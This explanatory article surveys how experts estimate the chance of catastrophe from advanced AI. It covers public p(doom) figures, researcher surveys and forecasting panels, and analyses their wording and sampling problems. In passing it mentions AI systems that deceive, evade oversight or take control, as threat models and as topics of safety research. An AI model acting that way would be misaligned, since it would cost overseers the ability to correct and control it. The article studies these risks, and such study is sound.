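# Expert optimism and pessimism about advanced AI

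## What optimism and pessimism mean, and who counts as an expert

AI researchers, employees of AI companies, economists and professional forecasters disagree about whether advanced AI will do mainly good or mainly harm. Optimists expect faster science, better medicine and far greater wealth. Pessimists expect anything from mass unemployment to human extinction. Many people think both futures are possible. The dispute reached the general public in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 language model and several senior researchers began to warn about AI. Much of the debate since then has been about p(doom), a person's informal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

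### The famous numbers

Published values of p(doom) range from almost 0% to almost 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, at 99.99%. Elon Musk, whose companies build the Grok models, estimates around 20%, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimates 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind today's systems, estimates 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and was Meta's chief AI scientist, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and in 2024 he put it below 0.01%.

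These people were mostly answering different questions. Yampolskiy's figure comes from the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), where Fridman introduces him as someone who puts the chance of AI killing all humans at 99.99% "and many more nines". When Fridman asked him directly, Yampolskiy wanted to know the time frame, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. Yampolskiy then compared controlling AI to perpetual motion, saying that control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs on the first try and none for a century afterwards. The time frame matters because a steady risk of 9% a year compounds to about 99.99% over a hundred years, but only to about 60% over ten.

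Amodei's 25% estimate has a clear date but refers to a vague outcome. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) on 17 September 2025, he said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He didn't mention extinction or a year, and he left no probability for a middling outcome, which sounds more like a way of talking than a worked-out distribution. Musk's 20% is even vaguer, because Axios reports it without an event or an original date, next to a July 2025 remark that AI would most likely be good.

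Hinton has given more numbers than any of them, and the event keeps shifting underneath. In March 2023 an interviewer from CBS asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, and he laughed and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", as *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* records. In 2024 he put the existential threat above 50%. That quotation now circulates on a campaigning book's website, in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, but it was his personal impression; after allowing for what other experts thought, he came down to 10% to 20%. In spring 2025, in an interview that Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* covers, the 10% to 20% was the chance that AI systems take over. A few weeks later, in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, it was the chance that they "wipe us out". By July he was speaking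 of a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within twenty years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*

Takeover, extinction and catastrophic harm are different events, and one could happen without the others. Hinton's time span has also changed. In a BBC interview of September 2026, reported by the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 (2026) in *“AI教父”辛顿*, he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate for the death of everyone, and said the danger might be ten years away or less, where he had once thought thirty to fifty. The drop from 20% the year before does not necessarily mean his view has become milder, because 20% over twenty years and 10% over ten both come to about 1% a year if spread evenly, and the newer figure is for a worse event.

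Hinton has never claimed that any of these numbers are very reliable. He told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are making a wild guess and "just giving you their gut feeling". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further in September 2026, telling CBS News that extinction predictions were irresponsible and had no basis in science (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). He said much the same of Hinton's estimate in particular. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, since nobody would get on a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing.

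Huang is right that there is no record of past cases from which anyone could calculate a frequency, but without one he can't derive a figure near zero either. A p(doom) conveys roughly how worried an informed person is. Hinton told CBS that pretty much all the experts would put the chance of a takeover somewhere between 1% and 99%. Going by the figures above, LeCun and Yampolskiy both fall outside even that wide range.

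Sorting people by their reasons works better than sorting them by their numbers. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* arranges estimates by whether each person thinks external controls on AI can be enough, and it includes a warning that conditions, time spans and definitions of doom vary. They can vary even between one person's estimates. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, gave two figures that could each accurately be reported as his p(doom). He put about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on an AI takeover.

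### What "optimist" can mean

The word "optimist" can describe at least three attitudes toward AI: expecting it to do more good than harm, thinking a catastrophe very unlikely, or wanting it developed fast. People often assume that someone who has one of these attitudes also has the others.

A hypothetical survey respondent gives 65% to a good outcome, 20% to a neutral one and 15% to an existential catastrophe. She is a net optimist, meaning she thinks good outcomes are more likely than bad ones. But her p(doom) is 15%, in the middle of Hinton's range, so a newspaper that asked only for that number would call her a pessimist. We also can't tell from her three numbers whether she wants development to speed up. She may want to wait if she thinks five more years of safety research would reduce the 15%. Concern for patients who would die before new medicines arrived might make her want to go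 ahead, as might a belief that delay would only let more careless developers take the lead.

Someone with a low p(doom) can also be a pessimist overall. Imagine an economist who expects wages to fall and wealth to become concentrated, and so gives 30% to good outcomes, 20% to neutral ones, 49% to bad but survivable ones and 1% to catastrophe. He is a net pessimist, though his p(doom) is one-fifteenth of hers.

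Real people also hold these mixed views. By his own estimate, Amodei is a net optimist by three to one, but that leaves a one in four chance of disaster, far higher than the risk people accept when they fly. Axios reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told Fridman in 2025 that he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high".

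A "net optimist" thinks good outcomes from advanced AI are more likely than bad ones, but the label doesn't reflect how good or bad those outcomes would be. A net optimist can think advanced AI is a terrible gamble without contradicting herself, because a 15% chance of extinction may matter more to her than a 65% chance of prosperity.

### The vocabulary of advanced AI

A forecast also depends on how capable the forecaster imagines the AI to be, and the field has several overlapping terms for advanced systems. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition is based on effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind.

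High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a survey term that now means machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey run in 2012 and 2013, set a lower bar, asking about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom wanted a new term because the existing ones would have tied the questionnaire to particular camps. One expert still wrote back to object that it was unclear what a typical human was.

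Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or beats skilled people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary enough to change what a forecast means. Yampolskiy told Fridman that the term used to mean a system that could perform in any domain where a human could. He thought that, averaged across common human tasks, the systems of 2024 already beat the average person. He also complained that people had begun to say AGI when they meant superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A prediction about what happens "after AGI" could therefore be about systems that already exist or about ones that have yet to be built.

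Recursive self-improvement is one possible route from human-level AI to superintelligence. In this process, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. Pessimists worry about it mainly because it could happen quickly, leaving people little time to notice and correct a fault.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. This definition doesn't specify whose goals these are or whether they are good. Yampolskiy points out that the system might have to satisfy its creator, its owner or humanity as a whole, who disagree about many things. Successful alignment would also address only part of what people fear. Axios divides the feared paths into humans losing control of powerful AI and humans using it as a weapon, and an AI aligned in this narrow sense could still help a terrorist design a virus.

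### Who counts as an expert

The choice of experts can affect a survey's results as much as the choice of question. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, participants in two conferences on the theory and prospects of general AI gave average probabilities of 18% and 24% for an existential catastrophe, while members of a Greek AI association and the field's most cited authors gave 6% and 8%. All four groups could reasonably be called experts. The conference participants had also chosen to spend several days discussing the subject, which may be a cause or a result of their worry.

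Researchers who publish machine-learning papers are the easiest group to survey, because their names are on the papers. They know which methods work, where current models fail and which published results to distrust. Most of them specialise narrowly, and someone who has spent ten years on image recognition may have thought very little about whether AI could cause human extinction.

Staff at frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, use new models before release, know what the next training run will attempt and hear what went wrong in testing. Their estimates therefore draw on evidence that an academic may lack. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% in September 2026. Company staff also have money and careers at stake, and the way they speak can mislead outsiders. According to Axios' *AI's extinction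 debate breaks containment*, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, while outsiders hear something like a warning from an aircraft maker's head of safety.

Safety researchers, who overlap with both of these groups, study how AI systems deceive, evade oversight or pursue the wrong goal. They are best placed to judge whether the mechanisms pessimists describe occur in practice and whether existing tests would catch them. But few people enter the field unless they already think the danger is serious, so the field's average opinion partly reflects who chose to join.

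Economists know how earlier technologies spread through firms and affected wages and prices, and why decades could pass between an invention and its effect on output. Most AI researchers lack this knowledge. But it comes from studying steam engines, electricity and computers, and may apply less well to advanced AI, which, unlike them, could do research to develop its own successors.

Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. They are good at weighing evidence from fields outside their own and at avoiding overconfidence. But they earned their records on questions that resolve in months or a few years, and nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction.

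Building a neural network does not guarantee understanding it, so having built one is not enough reason to let developers settle the matter. In the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton explains that a programmer writes the procedure by which a network learns, but the network then extracts its structure from data, and nobody programmed the result. Amodei said much the same at the Council on Foreign Relations: "we grow them more than we build them". Developers know how they trained a network, but they find out much of what the training produced by testing the network afterwards.

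Even a complete understanding of an AI system would leave most of its effects on society uncertain, because they also depend on who buys it and on how rivals, courts, voters and armies respond. The engineers who developed chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators in the late 1920s understood their product well, and it was safe in a kitchen. But in the 1970s, atmospheric chemists worked out that it would damage the ozone layer.

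The builders' knowledge is directly relevant to some parts of the forecast. Whether anyone can keep a very capable system under control is largely a technical question, so a safety researcher's opinion on it deserves more weight than an economist's. An economist is better placed to judge how fast firms would replace their clerks. To give a single p(doom), a person has to combine several such judgments, most of them outside their own field. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, explained in 2023 how he had arrived at about 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, either on its own or directed by people, would then act against humanity on a large scale. Few people are better qualified than Bengio to estimate the first probability, but the second depends partly on crime,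 war and politics.

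## What surveys of AI researchers find

To find out how common each view is, someone has to ask many ordinary researchers the same questions. A list of famous estimates can't show this, because journalists tend to quote people with striking opinions. AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, ran its largest survey of this kind in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals.

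### The 2023 baseline

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and then to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The survey gave rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of an extremely good effect and human extinction as an example of an extremely bad one.

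Of the respondents, 68% were net optimists, meaning they thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists, about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

In the 2023 survey, the median probability researchers gave for an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. A few very worried people can produce a gap like this. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 12 and 50%, their median would be 5% and their mean 9%. If the most worried researcher then changed her answer from 50% to 10%, the mean would drop to 5% and the median would stay the same. Something similar happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the median stayed at 5%.

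In January 2024, many headlines announced that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. The 5% figure was a median, but the headlines presented it as a shared belief. Of the respondents, 42% gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, 38% gave it 10% or more, and only about a fifth gave an answer in between.

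Each respondent also received one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A respondent could therefore give a high probability while expecting humanity to survive.

| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, as one of five | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
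| The same, within the next hundred years | 655 | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment | 661 | 51% |

In this table, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction from losing control of AI, while 47% gave at least that chance to extinction from AI by any route. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. With groups of this size, random variation could account for the four-point gap. Naming a mechanism may also make a disaster easier to picture, and so make it seem more likely. Either way, differences of a few points between such figures mean very little. Under every wording of the question, more than a third of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

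The same respondents didn't seem especially alarmed in their other answers to Grace and colleagues. More than half thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A majority rated the danger that an advanced system will do exactly what someone asks for, rather than what they want, as a very important problem or one of the field's most important, but respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. The spread of false information ranked highest among eleven worrying scenarios for the next thirty years, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

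When asked what rate of global AI progress over five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% of researchers chose a slower rate than the current one, 39% a faster one and 27% no change.

Some of the respondents' other forecasts may prove poor, including the 50% chance they gave to high-level machine intelligence by 2047. This kind of error affects the question about good and bad outcomes less, because it told people to assume that such machines would arrive. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that period and respondents brought their forecast for high-level machine intelligence forward by thirteen years. The same researchers might be more worried today, but this comparison, the only one available from a period of fast progress, points the other way.

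### What worries researchers most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. They asked how AI's benefits compare with its risks, rather than asking for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 questionnaires and reports that 87% of the researchers said the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, while 9% said the risks are greater. In a 2023 British government survey that included the same question, the corresponding figures for the public were 57% and 28%.

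The 87% isn't comparable to the 68% of net optimists in 2023. The London figure includes people who expect benefits and harms to balance out as well as people who see a clear gain, whereas Grace and colleagues counted someone as a net optimist only if they rated good outcomes as more likely than bad ones. The London respondents also weren't told to imagine machines that outperform humans at everything, so they could answer with the AI of 2024 in mind.

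O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 written answers and sorted them into about fifty categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by careless or inappropriate use at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and lost jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk got 3.4%, less than hype.

That 3.4% depends on how the team drew its categories. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%). One researcher in this last group warned of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is very close to what Grace and colleagues asked about. All five categories together account for 12% of the answers, or less if some answers fell into more than one. Merging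 the categories about use in the same way shows that nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious, careless, excessive or uncritical use. Whether or not the categories are merged, many more researchers worry about what people will do with AI than about AI getting out of control.

The London team's own short account is RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and the full title includes the answer that the survey "suggests not". That is more than the survey question can support, because a person who names one greatest worry may have several others.

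A hypothetical researcher in medical imaging could have taken part in both surveys. In October 2023 she gives 20% to an extremely good future, 40% to a good one, 20% to a neutral one, 15% to a bad one and 5% to an extremely bad one. She is a net optimist, with three times as much probability on good outcomes as on bad ones, and her 5% matches the median. The next June she answers that the benefits outweigh the risks. Asked for her greatest worry, she writes about fake videos in election campaigns, because she saw one that week. Her opinions haven't changed and they don't conflict. If every researcher had answered as she did, one team could have reported that researchers see a 5% chance of catastrophe, and the other that none of them considers catastrophe the main worry.

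Her 5% may not be a serious estimate. People who face a one in twenty chance of death don't usually worry about lesser problems, and for many respondents 5% may just mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", in which case they could as easily have answered 1%. Or she may mean the 5% but worry about fake videos because they are already here and she could do something about them, while she thinks the machines in question are decades away. Neither team collected the data to tell these explanations apart.

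In the London survey, 5% of respondents who consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, against 1% of those who don't. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, and 51% of respondents agreed that it was inevitable. This suggests that what people expect the technology to become affects which danger they think of first, although the great majority of those who think AGI is coming named something else.

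### Ambivalence, and where it stops

Other surveys suggest that a mixture of hope and worry is normal in the field. Luye Bao and two colleagues asked 2,352 AI scientists about AI's risks and benefits and used a statistical model to group people with similar answers. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, while 20.6% were simply positive and 9.5% were sceptical. Among the public, 21.2% saw both high risks and high benefits, 4.4% were simply positive and 25.3% were sceptical. The scientists were therefore more hopeful than the public, but about half of the difference came from the larger share of scientists who also saw high risks.

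The Pew Research Center found a similar gap in 2024, when it compared 1,013 American AI experts with the general public. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Both groups still wanted more regulation.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received survey responses from 475 of its members and others in the field. Of these, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing artificial general intelligence directly, and 76% thought that scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce such intelligence. The second result is now more dated than the first, because companies' methods have changed a good deal. It still helps explain why so few researchers rank extinction as their top concern,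 since people who doubt that current methods lead to human-level machines have little reason to worry about what those machines would do.

People who work on AI risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey at a summit on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, five times the median for an extremely bad outcome in the 2023 survey. The respondents had thought much harder about the problem than the average AI researcher, but they had also chosen to attend a meeting on the subject, like the most worried groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The guest list was selective even within AI safety. One reader of the results objected that it underrepresented other groups, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, who might well have given even higher numbers.

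MIT Sloan describes a more broadly recruited study, in which 272 international experts assessed a range of AI risks. It used the Delphi method, where participants answer, see how the group answered, and then reconsider. According to MIT Sloan, the estimates for catastrophic risks were far above the standard thresholds for tolerable risk. This can be consistent with the optimistic majorities in the other surveys, because thresholds for catastrophe are usually set very low, and someone's estimate can exceed them even if they expect AI to do a great deal of good.

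### Are the numbers any good?

The main criticisms of the AI Impacts survey concern the framing of its questions, the people behind it, and the possibility that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Each can also be raised against the London survey.

O'Donovan and colleagues make the complaint about framing most directly. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how diverse and unsure they are. The claim that it hides their diversity and uncertainty seems wrong, because Grace and colleagues published the spread of individual answers, and the most obvious thing about those answers is how much they disagree. The objection about privileged knowledge is fairer, and Grace and colleagues largely concede it. They write that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and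 that the answers should not be treated as "a reliable guide to objective truth".

The survey also found that wording can badly distort the forecasts. People asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing gave a date about 17 years away, while people asked for the probability by certain fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. A question about when machines would be able to do every human occupation sounds almost the same as one about every human task, but the answer was 2116 instead of 2047.

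For catastrophic risks, the effect may be far larger. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they were first shown examples of very unlikely events with their odds. The AI researchers saw no such examples. Grace and colleagues reply that people with quantitative training may be harder to sway, and that the respondents who had thought most about AI risk gave higher probabilities, even though practice with small numbers should have lowered their estimates. The second point is weaker than it looks, because people who already fear a danger tend to think about it more.

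The four versions of the extinction question got similar answers, but that doesn't settle the matter either. None of the four gave people a scale for small probabilities, so all four could be too high for the same reason. Respondents did give slightly higher probabilities when asked only about extinction than when it was one of five boxes to fill in, so the five-box format doesn't explain why people put a few percent on it.

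The wording of the London questions also affects the answers. "What one thing most worries you" invites whatever comes to mind first, which favours dangers already in the news. Because it allows only one answer, it misses a danger that thousands of people consider their second greatest. The word "worries" also mixes up how likely something is, how bad it would be and how soon it would come. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in their own question about how much concern each scenario deserves.

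The complaint about sponsors is that AI Impacts concentrates on existential risk and that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which have a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI, paid for the work. An article in Scientific American included a warning that the survey "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective". Grace and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and published the full questionnaire and the anonymised data, so critics can look for bias. A better check is to compare the results with surveys by people who have no connection with AI Impacts. In a 2023 Generation Lab poll of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic. That 72% is close to the 68% of net optimists in the AI Impacts survey. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly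 cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the mixture of general optimism and a large worried minority clearly doesn't depend on who runs the survey.

O'Donovan and colleagues also have a point of view. They work at a centre for responsible innovation, present their 3% as a corrective to the attention that AI safety gives to "long-term, speculative risks", and want policymakers to turn to more immediate harms. They also decided which written answers counted as existential risk. None of this makes the result wrong, and they published the whole table of categories, so readers can add them up differently. But a sponsor's point of view is no more reason to dismiss the Berkeley survey than the London one.

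Grace and colleagues reached 18,459 working email addresses and got answers from 15% of them, which they say is normal for a survey of this size. To avoid attracting only people with strong feelings about AI, they described the subject vaguely in the invitation and offered everyone $50. They had first tested the payment on a small group, and many more people responded than in a group offered nothing. Payment helps because it brings in people who don't care much about the topic. Only about 10% of those who took part said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so activists didn't dominate the sample.

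Response bias could still have affected the results. If only 20% of all the researchers invited would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability of 10% or more, rather than the 38% found among respondents, then these worried researchers must have responded at about two and a half times the rate of everyone else. That is possible, but it would be surprising given that the invitation was vague and offered a cash reward.

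The London survey does worse on this test. The team emailed 99,516 people and offered no payment. Its response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only 5.3% finished it, and the 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3% of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who enjoy answering such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field. The questionnaire was also available only in English, and 77% of those who answered worked in universities or research organisations, while industry researchers differed on some points. A larger sample makes the estimates more precise but does not correct the bias from an unrepresentative group of respondents.

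Still, non-response seems unlikely to overturn the main finding. Even if researchers whose greatest worry is extinction had been only half as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be just under 7%. The date of the survey is a bigger problem. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the team collected answers before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. Those models and their successors changed many people's expectations about how quickly AI would improve.

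### The November 2026 survey

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in the newest survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This would be a large shift from 2023, when 35% preferred slower progress. But the original study has not been found, and its sample, sponsor and exact question are unknown.

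Support for "slowing or stopping" is especially hard to interpret without the wording of the question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect every project equally. A researcher might accept a slower pace on those terms but oppose it if only her own country or company had to slow down. "Slowing or stopping" also groups people who want six more months of testing with people who want the work to end. And if the researchers invited were mostly people who study the dangers of AI, a bare majority for restraint would be lower than one might expect.

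## What forecasting panels expect

Forecasting panelists predict events defined precisely enough to check, whereas the researchers' answers in these surveys can't be judged for accuracy because there will be no way to look up whether AI turned out "extremely bad". The Forecasting Research Institute has run two large panels on the future of AI. Its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, led the research that first identified superforecasters.

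### How a panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer of the two, which has questioned the same people roughly once a month since June 2025. Each question names an event or quantity, a date, and the rules for deciding the answer. One asks what share of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. Members see past values, give low, middle and high estimates, and write down their reasons. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each round.

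The accuracy prizes depend on a scoring rule that rewards honesty. A common rule for yes-or-no questions squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If she believes the chance is 60%, her expected score is 0.24. Exaggerating to 90% would raise it to 0.33, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

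Scoring forecasts against outcomes works for a question about 2027, but the outcome of a question about 2100 will come too late to affect the forecasters' reputations or rewards. Panels therefore ask about both near and distant dates, hoping that accuracy on the near ones will show whose distant forecasts to trust.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute first tried this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. The organisers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

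The experts put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI one, while the experts thought an AI catastrophe was about 50% more likely than a nuclear one.

Four months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. The debate may have been less thorough than the organisers hoped, since one participant recalled losing motivation because of the effort it took. The groups also came from different circles, as 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a wider gap, 20% against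 0.12%, in a later and smaller exercise designed to find out why such people disagree.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting far more carbon capture and far cheaper green hydrogen than was achieved.

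The experts' better forecasts on the four AI questions are weak evidence that they are also right about AI risk. The questions are closely related, because one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, accounts for most of the error on all four. The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero.

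We learn even less from the absence of a catastrophe so far. Suppose one person gives a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe between 2022 and 2100, another gives 2.1%, and both spread the risk evenly over the years. The first forecast implies a 98.7% chance of no catastrophe in the first eight years, and the second implies 99.8%. If none has happened by 2030, that will favour the second forecast by a factor of only 1.01, so waiting will not settle the disagreement in time to be useful.

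A good short-run record does show sound general judgment, but many of the 38 questions tested little else because they concerned rare events or slow trends. Someone who always predicted no change would have done at least as well as the typical participant. Predicting a catastrophe also requires predicting how governments and companies will respond to powerful AI. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that forecasting skill doesn't carry over well from technology to politics, citing a well-known 2021 scenario for 2026 whose technical predictions held up while its political and cultural ones mostly failed.

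### The expert panel in 2026

The newer panel, usually called LEAP, began with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the recruiters' lists had completed a survey by late 2025, a lower rate than in the AI Impacts survey. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the group the team set out to represent but 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave their answers less weight, and the main results barely changed. However, weighting can't correct the results if, for example, the economists who joined think differently from those who didn't.

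The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5% of the panel's experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, as did 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. The experts' figure is almost the same as the 56% that Pew found in 2024. The public's figure is far above Pew's 17%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Americans have become more positive about AI, because the panel's members of the public were mostly people who had been especially diligent in earlier research projects.

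In the next round, held in May and June, the questions were about harm, and the experts were more pessimistic than the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause at least one event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, while the median member of the public gave 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

The panel then estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe under two assumptions about progress by 2030. Its definition of catastrophe was almost identical to the tournament's. Under slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, while under rapid progress it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A further round in June and July used the same method to forecast AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Experts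 Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
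| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

For comparison, the three diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, and US life expectancy is now 79. Under rapid progress, the experts also expected economic growth in rich countries to reach 5% a year by 2050, up from about 2%, but not to speed up much in poorer ones. They put the chance of growth in rich countries being 10% or more at one in ten. They doubted that any of this would make people more satisfied with their lives. In most of the forecasts, the world's average rating, now 5.44 on a ten-point scale, stayed below about 5.6 until 2040.

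Rapid progress raises both the expected benefits and the risk of catastrophe in the table, so a person can't choose the ten extra years of life without the extra risk. If progress is rapid, the experts think the benefits will probably happen and that a catastrophe probably won't. The median forecast of 95 years is a guess about the middle of the range, so a one in ten chance that a large part of humanity dies early would hardly change it.

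Economists on this panel were no harder to impress than computer scientists, despite their reputation. The organisers compared the forecasts of economists, computer scientists, company staff and policy researchers in pairs, and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. Like the other groups, the economists made forecasts that fall between the boldest predictions and the most dismissive ones. In 2025, the median expert expected the number of American white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Dario Amodei was warning at the time of 10% to 20% unemployment within five years. A quarter of the experts expected white-collar employment to shrink by 4% or more. The question didn't ask how much of the change AI would cause, so we can't tell from the answers whether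 the experts blamed AI for the slowdown.

### Why one overall number hides so much

The panel also put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. Its conditional figures, 2% and 10%, are more informative, because an overall forecast mixes opinions about how likely the condition is and what would follow from it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, illustrates conditional forecasts by asking how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

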